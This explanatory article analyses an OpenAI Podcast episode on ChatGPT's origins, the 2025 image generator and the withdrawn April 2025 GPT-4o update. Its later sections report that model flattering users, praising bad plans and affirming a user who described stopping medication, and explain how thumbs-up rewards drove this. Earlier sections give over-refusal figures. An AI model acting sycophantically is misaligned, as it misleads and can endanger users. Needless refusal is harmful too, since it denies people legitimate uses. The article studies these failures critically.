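# Mark Chen and Nick Turley on ChatGPT's origins: the OpenAI Podcast episode of July 2025

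## The episode, and how ChatGPT was named and launched

On 1 July 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes the ChatGPT chatbot, released the second episode of its podcast, *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2025). The host, Andrew Mayne, who used to work at OpenAI, talked for 67 minutes with Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Nick Turley, then the head of ChatGPT. In *My interview with the team who made ChatGPT*, Mayne called the two guests "fun to work with". OpenAI advertises the series as "told by the people closest to the work". That description is fair, but it is also a reason for caution, because the executives are discussing a product their company sells, on the company's own podcast, with a former colleague.

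Neither guest had a senior title when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Chen had been at OpenAI since 2018, according to the chip designer Arm, whose chief executive has also interviewed him, and remembers being "just member of technical staff". Turley had come from Dropbox and Instacart, according to a profile by Muppidi, Drew and colleagues, and first worked on OpenAI's product for software developers. Chen was still chief research officer on 30 September 2026, when Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized an interview with him. OpenAI merged its product teams in May 2026, and The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* reported that Turley was moving to the enterprise division while Ashley Alexander, who had run health products, took over consumer products. The Key Executives describes Turley's new job as head of enterprise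 products.

The launch of ChatGPT takes up roughly the first eleven minutes of the conversation. The episode also covers the image generator that surprised the company in March 2025, the flattering model update OpenAI withdrew that April, political bias, memory and privacy, coding tools, the skills people may need in future, and guesses about the next year or so.

ChatGPT began as a new interface to an existing model, GPT-3.5, a successor to the GPT-3 of 2020. The letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer", which Chen joked that half of OpenAI's own researchers get wrong. "Pre-trained" means that the model has first learned from a large amount of text, which makes it good at continuing a passage but much less good at answering a question. Post-training then teaches the model to answer users in a chosen manner. In *Nick Turley*, an August 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, Turley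 told the host, Lenny Rachitsky, that OpenAI's researchers first taught the models to follow instructions, so that "summarize this" produced a summary and not just more text. They then extended the method to conversations with several turns.

### The name and the ten days

Turley said in the OpenAI episode that the team had planned to call the chatbot "Chat with GPT-3.5" but simplified the name in a late-night decision. When Mayne asked whether this was the night before the launch, Turley answered "Roughly", adding that it might have been the day before and that everything was a blur by then. Later accounts omitted this uncertainty. The headline of Windows Central's *OpenAI almost shipped ChatGPT with a different name* included "a late-night twist", and Turley later told Rachitsky, without qualification, that the change had happened "the night before".

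The few hours matter less than the discarded name, which is evidence of what the team expected. Turley told Rachitsky that they were trying to be as nerdy as they could because they thought of it as a research demo and did not expect a successful product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described ChatGPT in similar terms at the time. In the announcement thread, which Willison (2025) reproduced on ChatGPT's third anniversary, he called it "an early demo of what's possible" and said it had many limitations.

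How long ChatGPT took to make depends on when one starts counting, and Turley started at different points in his two interviews. In July he said that weeks before the launch "we hadn't started on the project yet, I think". In August he started earlier, saying that OpenAI had decided it wanted a consumer product at about the time GPT-4 finished training, months before the public saw that model. OpenAI's existing product, the API, let other companies' software call its models. Turley complained that every change to a model broke customers' apps, which kept OpenAI from experimenting quickly, and that user feedback reached OpenAI only through the developers of those apps.

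A group of staff held a hackathon to build whatever they liked on top of GPT-4. Nearly everyone proposed some kind of "super assistant". There were also narrower ideas, such as a bot that would join meetings and a coding tool, but whenever the team tried these out, people wanted to use them for something else. After a couple of months, Turley and the others lost patience with special-purpose tools and decided to ship something open-ended. It took them ten days. The team was made up of volunteers, including someone from the supercomputing group who had once built an iPhone app and someone in research who had written a little server code.

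techyes (2024) carries a history from The Verge that goes back further still, to December 2021 and a project named WebGPT, a tool that could search the internet and write answers. The team borrowed its conversational interface for GPT-3.5. These accounts are compatible. The ten days covered the packaging, and the research underneath took much longer, as Turley himself told Rachitsky. But someone who heard only the July version would come away thinking that OpenAI had dashed off the whole thing in November, which is a better story than the true one.

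### The night before

Chen told a story that he described as very famous inside OpenAI. The night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and then its chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions. Chen recalled that Sutskever found "maybe" five of the answers acceptable. Chen said there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch at all, and they didn't know whether anyone would respond if they did.

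This is a good anecdote but thin evidence. Chen did not say what the questions were, what counted as acceptable, or whether he was in the room. The score would not have settled much anyway, since five out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about a fifth to about four fifths. The anecdote does convey the mood, and here other accounts support him. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes in February 2023 that "none of us were that enamored by it". The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes this remark along with the magazine's report that the company nearly did not release the chatbot. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that staff had started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess, in the passage Willison excerpted, was 100,000.

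The team also argued about what to leave out. ChatGPT launched without history, so users could not return to earlier conversations. Turley said the team expected people to want this feature but held it back to keep the project small and get feedback as early as possible. It was the first thing users asked for. He repeated this to Rachitsky almost word for word. The team was also tempted to keep training, because two more weeks might always produce a better model, but Turley said he was glad they had not waited. The approaching holidays served as a deadline, and Mayne remembered that anything at the company that missed a certain point in November usually slipped to February.

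In August Turley said the plan had been to release ChatGPT just before the holidays, come back and collect the data, and then wind it down. Nobody mentioned this in the July discussion of the launch. If he is right, the decision on the last night was smaller than Chen's account suggests, because OpenAI was deciding whether to run an experiment for a few weeks with a model that developers could already use.

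Neither Turley nor Chen mentions competition in the July episode. Turley attributes the hurry to the holidays and the wish to learn quickly. According to Briefly's third-anniversary article, *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, Altman pressed ahead while some employees worried that the company was rushing out an unfinished product. He hoped to beat a competitor to market and, as in Turley's account, to see how ordinary people would use the technology. The competitor was most likely Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, which had a chatbot called Claude and was holding it back. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT came out, later co-wrote a paper that contrasted the two companies' decisions. It presented Anthropic's delay as a way of avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off elsewhere.

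Toner said on The TED AI Show in May 2024 that OpenAI had not told the board about ChatGPT in advance and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. Hao and Warzel reported that the launch was so quiet that many employees who had not worked on ChatGPT, including some in safety roles, did not realize it had happened. Management had told staff not to frame it as a product launch, according to Briefly, and "low-key research preview" became such a joke inside the company that people put it on laptop stickers.

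If managers believed they were putting a chat window on an old model for a month, they may have seen nothing to notify anyone about. That innocent explanation is harder to accept if they were also racing a competitor, because then somebody thought the launch mattered. In November 2023, days after the board had fired Altman and he had returned, Hao told Tech Policy Press that OpenAI had always had its dramas but that the stakes were lower before ChatGPT. She and Warzel traced that crisis back to the release. The 2025 episode's account of the launch mentions no objections beyond those about the quality of the answers.

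### Four days, and then the outages

Turley recalled the takeoff day by day, after saying that everyone remembers that confusing time slightly differently. On the first day he assumed the dashboard was broken. On the second, Japanese Reddit users seemed to have discovered the site, and he thought it might be a local phenomenon. On the third he accepted that it was going viral but expected it to die off. By the fourth he thought "it's gonna change the world".

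The speed is not in doubt. Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached a million users within its first five days, at least ten times the highest guess in the betting pool for a full week. Turley's certainty on day four is harder to believe. Mayne recalled in the same conversation that Altman stood up at the Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, and told the staff that the excitement would die down. Turley may have been well ahead of his chief executive, but more likely he remembers the sequence as neater than it was. When he told the story to Rachitsky, he left out the days and included an extra stage, in which he could see that people kept coming back but did not understand why.

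OpenAI was not ready to run a consumer product. It ran out of database connections and GPUs, the chips that run the models, and some of its outside providers limited how many requests it could make. ChatGPT kept going down. The team put up an error page called the "fail whale", after Twitter's old one, with a tongue-in-cheek poem about the outage that Turley thinks GPT-3 wrote. The page got them through the winter break, after which they decided they could not go on like this. Turley said they eventually had something they could serve to everyone.

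His August account explains part of that "eventually". OpenAI introduced paid subscriptions to turn away demand. It needed a way to separate people who seriously wanted to use ChatGPT from the rest, and charging money happened to do that. Turley described something like a panic attack over the price, because the site kept failing and there was no time to work it out properly. He posted a form with four standard pricing questions on Discord, a chat service, and that is roughly how the company arrived at $20 a month. In *Inside ChatGPT*, Rachitsky lists the decision not to use a waitlist among the accidental choices that had large effects. A waitlist would have reduced the load on the servers, but it would presumably also have slowed ChatGPT's early growth.

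### Why the builders were surprised

Chen attributes the misjudgment to how quickly people who build a model adapt to its abilities. They then struggle to see the model as someone with no exposure to its training would, and they miss that "there is real magic there". Turley's August interview makes this explanation more plausible, although he did not draw the connection himself. The ChatGPT volunteers had spent months building on GPT-4, so GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, looked poor when they had to judge it.

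Still, habituation can't be the whole explanation. Outside developers had not grown used to GPT-4, and by Turley's account they had been able to use GPT-3.5 for six months or more before the launch without anything like the same excitement. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said in the same article that the models' raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ much, but that ChatGPT was easier to access and use.

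The changes were in post-training and access. Leike thought that ChatGPT was better aligned with what people want from such a system, in that it talks in dialogue and tries to be helpful. Mayne similarly said that users no longer had to work so hard at phrasing a prompt. Turley told Rachitsky that anyone could have built something similar on the API, though perhaps with a slightly worse model, and that it would have taken off. He thought OpenAI did not appreciate how much it mattered to make ChatGPT free and give it a decent interface.

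Chen prefers to credit the model's generality, saying that demand grew because people realized it could handle any use they tried. The hackathon partly supports this explanation, since testers kept trying to use the narrow tools for other purposes. But GPT-3.5 was just as general in the spring of 2022, when hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of it. The evidence fits Turley's explanation better. OpenAI knew fairly well what the model could do but badly underestimated what would happen once anyone with a browser could try it for free.

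### From hardware to software

Both men took the same lesson from the launch, and the rest of the episode builds on it. OpenAI calls it iterative deployment, which means releasing models early and often, watching how people use them, and correcting or withdrawing what goes wrong. Chen first argued that usefulness is a spectrum. No level of capability suddenly makes a model useful to everyone, so a company can't wait for a model to reach that level before releasing it. Staff can debate what users will prefer, but that takes time and can't replace seeing how users respond. If a release goes badly, OpenAI can revert it. He said feedback had also become integral to safety and one of the main ways to improve the models.

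Turley compared the change in how OpenAI releases models to a move from hardware to software. OpenAI used to release models as a manufacturer ships devices. Launches were rare, took a long time and required a lot of capital, and each model had to be right because it wouldn't be updated later. With ChatGPT, the company began making frequent updates that it can withdraw if they don't work. This lowers the stakes of each release and, in his phrase, increases "the empiricism". He made the same comparison to Rachitsky, using GPT-3 as an example. OpenAI released it and moved on to GPT-4, leaving users with the model as it was.

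The launch strongly supports one part of this. OpenAI's people underestimated demand by a factor of ten or more, and it is hard to imagine an internal exercise that would have corrected them. Turley's own example of user feedback, that people first asked for chat history, is weaker evidence because the team had already guessed they would want it.

The launch supports Chen much less on safety. Feedback can hardly have been integral to safety at the start if some of the safety staff didn't know there was a product. In OpenAI's defense, developers had been using the underlying model for months, so any glaring danger had had time to show up, but that defense applies only to an old model. Reverting a model also stops further harm only once somebody has noticed the problem, and it doesn't help the people who used the model in the meantime.

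In August, Turley told Rachitsky that product development should move as fast as possible but that frontier models need a rigorous process before release, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, outsiders give their views and the company writes up the risks. He had not made this distinction in July, when he compared hardware with software. It is less clear where updates to existing models fall. He said he would like to ship improvements daily or even hourly, as ordinary software companies do, but that OpenAI did not yet know how to do so without disturbing the model's personality or making it worse at something else.

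## The image-generation surge of March 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT already used to answer questions. The release was the company's next big surprise, and Turley called it a "mini ChatGPT moment". He said in the OpenAI episode that the team had been looking at the generator for a while and thought people would like it, but that it was one of about 20 things they were launching. Chen said it surprised him too.

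### What changed from DALL-E

Until then ChatGPT had passed requests for pictures to DALL-E 3, a separate model. DALL-E 3 uses diffusion, starting from random noise and refining the whole picture step by step. GPT-4o is autoregressive. It predicts each piece of a picture from the pieces before it, much as a language model writes a sentence. Heinzman (2025) described the new system as working from top to bottom and side to side, which is slower than diffusion but can produce perfectly legible text, something DALL-E 3 had continually failed to do.

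Because the generator is part of the chat model, it can also use the conversation so far and any pictures the user has uploaded. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), someone designing a video game character can ask for changes in ordinary words, and the character will look consistent from one version to the next. Each picture took longer to make, often up to a minute.

Mayne thought DALL-E 3 was capable but seemed to tend toward a certain kind of image. He had also noticed that earlier models did badly on complicated requests, which he attributed to difficulty with variable binding, or keeping each attribute with the right object. For example, a model that is bad at binding may respond to "a red cat on a blue chair beside a green lamp" by drawing a blue cat on a green chair. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that other systems struggled with about five to eight objects,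 while GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20, but the post gave no test results for this comparison.

Chen said the team had paid a lot of attention to binding, but he attributed the demand to people often getting the picture they wanted on the first try. People "don't wanna pick the best out of a grid", he said. He also credited close prompt following, style transfer (redrawing a picture in another style) and the ability to upload a picture and change it. Turley agreed that people were amazed because something suddenly worked the way they had expected it to.

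This could feel so sudden because a modest improvement in binding can greatly reduce the number of attempts a picture needs. Suppose a prompt contains ten details and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 35% of its pictures will be right in every detail, so users will usually need several attempts. At 98% per detail, about 82% will be, and one attempt will usually be enough.

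Mayne asked whether the breakthrough came from taking a model on the scale of GPT-4 and having it make images. Chen replied that with a complicated pipeline "it's never just one thing", and mentioned good training and good post-training. This is probably true, but it gives an outsider little idea of which part mattered most. OpenAI's launch post adds only that the company trained the model on online images and text together, so that it learned how images relate to words and to each other, and followed this with "aggressive post-training".

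### A million users in an hour

Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT gained a million users in 60 minutes on Monday 31 March. Altman pointed out that the first million had taken five days in 2022, and spoke of "biblical demand". ChatGPT did not sustain that peak hourly rate, so the first-week totals are a better measure of how many people used the feature. OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) gives those totals as over 130 million users and more than 700 million images, or a little over five images per user.

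OpenAI was short of capacity, as it had been in 2022. It had promised free users the generator from the first day in its launch post, but Altman then said their access was "going to be delayed for a while". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* reported that free users had since received it, with limits, and that Altman was warning of further delays because of the shortage.

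Turley's favorite statistic, which is harder to check, was that about 5% of India's internet population had tried the image generator over the weekend. He said he remembered it "distinctly" and took it as a sign that OpenAI was reaching people who might never have thought of using ChatGPT. If roughly 900 million Indians were online, which is an assumption and not an OpenAI figure, 5% would be 45 million people, or about a third of everyone who used the feature worldwide in its first week.

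The published figures don't confirm this. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that week that India had become ChatGPT's fastest-growing market, but his post, quoted in Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom*, gave no number of Indian users. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* (2026) reports 100 million weekly users in India in February 2026. If Turley is right, nearly half that many Indians tried image generation on one weekend in spring 2025.

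That is possible, but Turley is unlikely to have meant the first weekend after the launch if free users were still waiting for access. He may have meant the next weekend, or he may have been remembering a broader count, such as everyone in India who opened ChatGPT. His general point is better supported. After OpenAI released Images 2.0 in 2026, Indian users made over a billion images with it in less than a month, more than users in any other country, according to the Free Press Journal.

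Use of the tools has kept growing. OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) and 4 billion in *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026). The November figure is nearly six times the total for the first week after the 2025 launch, although it also includes images made through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

### Anime, slide decks and Studio Ghibli

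One of the guests said that until launch day, the team was still deciding which use of the generator to show off. He said he was glad they had settled on anime, because "everyone looks good as an animated character".

In 2022, Turley had expected the original ChatGPT to be strictly utilitarian and was surprised when people used it for fun. With image generation, he expected memes and was surprised by how useful the pictures were for tasks such as planning home remodeling or making consistent illustrations for a slide deck. Chen mentioned infographics and comic book panels. Mayne's team had designed the podcast's set by uploading photos of chairs in the room and asking for a better arrangement.

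Turley's surprise is slightly odd, since OpenAI had advertised the generator for such purposes. The launch post begins with "workhorse imagery" such as logos and diagrams, and promises pictures that are "not only beautiful, but useful". Perhaps Turley had not believed the announcement, which would be understandable, since companies often call a new product useful before customers have tried it.

The guests and Mayne spoke only of "anime", but much of what people were making in late March imitated Studio Ghibli, whose co-founder Hayao Miyazaki is still a working artist and dislikes AI art. Fortune recalled in a second article on 14 April that Miyazaki had called the technology an "insult to life itself" in a 2016 documentary. The remark is good evidence of his general attitude, but he made it nine years before this generator existed.

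OpenAI had anticipated part of the problem. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document released with the generator, the company acknowledged that the model could imitate some artists when a prompt named them and that this worried creative people. It took what it described as a conservative approach, in which the system would refuse to make an image "in the style of a living artist".

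Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* noted that ChatGPT would now imitate animation studios, while restrictions on individual living artists remained. The distinction is defensible in general, because many people create a studio's style and no single career depends on it in the same way. It is much harder to defend for Ghibli, whose style is closely associated with Miyazaki. Fortune's first report described the new feature as one that simulates his artwork. If the rule was meant to protect living artists, it did not protect Miyazaki, because users could type the name of his studio instead.

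In an interview that April, Altman suggested a possible remedy, in which artists could opt in to having ChatGPT imitate them and receive a share of the revenue when users asked for their style. Fortune thought this was the first time he had proposed it. The proposal covers users' requests but leaves open whether OpenAI was entitled to train on the artists' pictures. The company was fighting several copyright lawsuits at the time.

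### Gray faces and the case for freedom

Mayne remembered that the first DALL-E would not draw people, which made it "not a very useful model". He asked whether OpenAI had loosened its rules because its culture had changed or because it had become better at controlling the models. Turley said both. He recalled that when he joined, OpenAI was very conservative about which capabilities to give users. He didn't think this was a bad instinct for people working on a new technology, but he said the company had since learned how many good uses an arbitrary restriction prevents.

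Turley's main example came from an earlier release. When OpenAI first let users upload pictures to ChatGPT, the staff debated whether to gray out every face. A model that can see a face can draw conclusions about the person or say something mean, and graying out faces would have been "a giant shortcut" around these problems. Turley wanted to "err on the side of freedom" and do the hard work, because a user might reasonably want feedback on makeup or a haircut. He preferred to allow such uses, study where they turned out to be harmful, and change the rules from there.

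Turley thought worst-case thinking was appropriate for risks that are existential or "just very, very bad", such as an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon. OpenAI assesses such risks under its Preparedness Framework. Turley objected that when less is at stake, worst-case thinking leads to very conservative decisions that block valuable uses. Chen added that many rounds of iterative deployment had given the company the confidence to push toward user freedom. OpenAI treated the image generator as a lower-stakes case. It stated in the system card addendum that the launch had not triggered any evaluations under the framework beyond those it had already run for GPT-4o.

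Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, had made much the same argument during launch week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang wrote that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas toward preventing real-world harm. Staff often caught themselves asking whether the world needed better memes if people could use them to hurt someone. Jang thought this was the wrong question, because it made staff justify small everyday benefits against hypothetical worst cases. Caution could also be insulting, as when the model used to refuse requests such as "make this person heavier", which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy.

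OpenAI's own tests give some idea of how often stricter safeguards block acceptable requests. The company automatically reran thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to make the system misbehave. With only the filters that check prompts and finished images, the system avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time and avoided wrongful refusals 94.1% of the time. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse requests, the first score rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%, which means violations fell by about a third and wrongful refusals more than doubled. On prompts meant to reflect real-world use, letting the chat model refuse made almost no difference to either score.

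These results support one of Turley and Jang's points, that refusals block a lot of harmless activity. They can't show whether the rules are right, because OpenAI counted an image as unsafe only if it broke the company's own policy. A fake photograph of a politician, for example, doesn't count as unsafe if the policy permits it.

OpenAI had tried to prevent DALL-E from making images of any public figure. It allowed GPT-4o to depict adult public figures, subject to bans on material such as erotic or hateful images, and let people who objected opt out. Jang explained that OpenAI should not decide who is "important enough" to deserve protection. But people had to find out about the opt-out list themselves and ask to be on it. In April, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that a flood of fake images of public figures had already appeared, and that politicians seemed either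 to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. The technology site BGR also objected to how easily ChatGPT could now make deepfakes. Willison (2025) was more sympathetic and highlighted Jang's statement that employees of AI labs should not be the arbiters of what people may create.

Children were an exception to the new permissiveness. At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit realistic photos of children, and it tuned its detection software to classify doubtful cases as children, knowing that it would sometimes mistake a young-looking adult for a child. The company said it would consider relaxing the ban later. Turley had rejected this ban-first approach for faces, but OpenAI used it for children even though a badly edited photo is far less dangerous than a bioweapon.

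That exception suggests that it matters who would be harmed, as well as how bad the worst case is. In Turley's haircut example, the user is the person in the photo, so someone hurt by a cruel or wrong answer can complain or stop using ChatGPT. A politician in a fake photograph someone else made, or an animator whose style has become a filter, may not use ChatGPT at all. Allowing a use first and studying the results works much less well for them, because OpenAI mostly hears from people who enjoy the pictures.

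Turley and Jang left out a commercial reason for loosening the rules. The Decoder pointed out that competitors such as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted image generation less, which may have put pressure on OpenAI to keep up.

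## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

A month after releasing the image generator, OpenAI updated GPT-4o again and had to withdraw the update within days. Mayne raised the incident in the OpenAI Podcast episode just after Turley had said that the company can pull back whatever doesn't work. Mayne joked that ChatGPT had been telling people they had an IQ of 190 or were the most handsome person in the world, which he had "no problem with personally". This fault is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

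### From rollout to rollback

The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, finished the next day, and then monitored early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as expected, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

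The new system prompt was a stopgap, because the fault lay in how OpenAI had trained the model and new instructions could only mask it. Jang told Reddit users just after the rollback that system prompts are too blunt to steer something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

Late on 29 April, OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a much longer post on 2 May, which Willison (2025) discussed in a commentary of the same title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. He called the first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

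At least four days passed between the release and Jang's explanation, though Mayne remembered "maybe forty eight hours". The gap between the end of the rollout and Sunday night's stopgap was closer to two days.

### More than flattery

According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A model can do all of this without complimenting the user. Someone furious with a colleague, for example, may like being told the anger is fully justified as much as being praised. OpenAI said such responses could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior.

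The examples users posted ranged from silly to alarming. In one that Willison (2025) called a favorite, ChatGPT described a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realized, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026.

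Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected worse cases. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another said that after an hour of conversation, the model insisted they were a divine messenger.

Some of these people were testing the model. VentureBeat described one user as pretending to have paranoid delusions, and To Vima reported that people on X and Reddit had started baiting the chatbot. The screenshots are therefore good evidence of what the model would say, but they don't reliably show how often it said such things to someone who was actually ill, and OpenAI published no figure for that.

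### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

When Mayne asked what had gone wrong, Chen began with RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. This means training a model with reward signals derived from people's judgments of its responses. It is the later part of post-training, after OpenAI has trained the model on examples of ideal responses, written by humans or by existing models. The reinforcement stage works as follows:

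1. OpenAI gives the model a prompt and has it write responses.
2. Each response gets a score from several reward signals, which may reflect whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules for model behavior, and whether users like it.
3. OpenAI adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

People can't grade every response at this scale, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. Chen said OpenAI uses a "very complicated mix of reward models". A reward model learns whatever distinguishes the answers people liked from the ones they didn't, including qualities those people might not defend if asked.

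Chen explained that a user who enjoys a conversation may click a thumbs-up, and OpenAI trains the model to respond in ways that would earn more thumbs-ups. If the company gets the balance wrong, the model can become more sycophantic, because users may enjoy hearing good things about themselves. Chen did not think this was good in the long term.

Chen's account is correct but incomplete, because he did not say what OpenAI had to balance the thumbs ratings against. According to OpenAI's post of 2 May, the April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not disclose what the primary signal measured.

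An invented example shows why the weighting matters so much. Suppose there are only two signals, a primary score P and a thumbs score T, and that w is the share of the total that depends on the thumbs:

total reward = (1 − w)·P + w·T

A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer is useful but unwelcome, so it has P = 0.8 and T = 0.4. A flattering answer has P = 0.5 and T = 0.9.

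| Weight on thumbs (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training favors candor when the weight is below 0.375 and flattery when it is above. Only the weight changes from row to row; the two answers and how much users like flattery stay the same. A company could therefore use thumbs data for some time without visible trouble, then get a noticeably different model after a moderate change to the training recipe.

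The same numbers also show how each change could have looked beneficial individually, as OpenAI said. Suppose two separate changes each move 0.2 of the weight from the primary signal to one that rewards flattery as strongly as the thumbs ratings do. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. With both, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64, so testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

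Real training has many more signals, and the switching point will differ by prompt. On a math problem, a flattering wrong answer should lose so much on correctness that no sensible weight could make up for it. Advice about a quarrel or a business plan has no answer key, so a flattering response loses less. That would explain how an update could do well at math and coding while telling people that their bad ideas were brilliant.

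OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and hedged most of it. It said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, also attributed part of the problem to a system message, which Georgetown Law quotes McLaughlin as saying on X had launched with the update and had unintended effects. Too much weight on user approval is still the best-supported cause, because OpenAI's two statements, Jang and Chen all point to it. No one outside the company, and perhaps no one inside it, knows how much each factor contributed.

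It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on this data before, despite collecting it for a couple of years. But three days before the longer post, OpenAI had described thumbs feedback as one of the ways it teaches its models to apply its principles, without suggesting that this was new. The company may have used the data less directly until April. User preferences had also shaped GPT-4o in other ways. According to To Vima, people involved in its training told the Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates. The model therefore probably already leaned somewhat toward agreeable answers.

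### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as math, coding and chat performance, and the results generally looked good. It also had safety evaluations that could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. A sycophantic answer can harm a well-meaning user, who may be pleased with it.

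No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave, included a rule against sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

The A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, also went well, but it had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI judges these trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up, so a good result mostly confirmed that the training had worked. If the trial was also short, it could not have shown much about how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time, which OpenAI later said it had neglected.

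OpenAI's own experts also tested the model by hand, which the company informally calls a vibe check. Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and A/B tests because of a few subjective complaints. It launched the update, and admitted a week later that this was "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers.

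That decision had some justification, because testers can always find something odd about a new model's tone, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. But the vibe check was the test most likely to catch a model that pleased users too much, because it was the only one that didn't depend on a fixed set of questions or on what users liked.

Chen said the danger "may be obvious in retrospect", but other researchers had seen it well in advance. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study that used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that lava is the only hazard in a volcanic eruption. In the study, models trained to predict human preferences sometimes favored a convincingly written answer that affirmed the user's mistake over a correct one. That is close to the mechanism Chen described, and test sets for sycophancy were publicly available. A test about false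 beliefs might have missed a model that encouraged someone to act on an angry impulse, but it would at least have alerted whoever approved the release to sycophancy.

Georgetown Law also points to departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 and a reported cut in testing time shortly before the update. These may have mattered, but the evidence for a link is circumstantial. The remaining testers still noticed that something was wrong, and OpenAI overruled them.

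### Version HH

In November 2025 the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It described how OpenAI had chosen the update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and narrowed them down to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff came to call HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that people in the trial liked its answers best and were more likely to return every day. The return rate had become an important measure for Turley's product team, and Turley was overseeing the update.

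Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. A member told the Times that the team had found HH "off". The model was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, and Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

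Most of this agrees with OpenAI's post. In both accounts, the test results were good, experts were uneasy, and OpenAI chose to rely on the results. But OpenAI says the testers had a vague feeling, mostly about style, while the Times's sources describe people who had identified the problem and were discussing it by name.

Careful wording may explain some of the difference. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and denied only that anyone had explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. The Slack channel could have been part of those wider discussions, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say when it began. The overruled team also has a reason to remember its warning as clearer than it was, and the company to remember it as vaguer. But over-the-top validation is a fairly good definition of sycophancy, so if the Times described the testers'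 complaint accurately, OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" understates it, whatever word the testers used.

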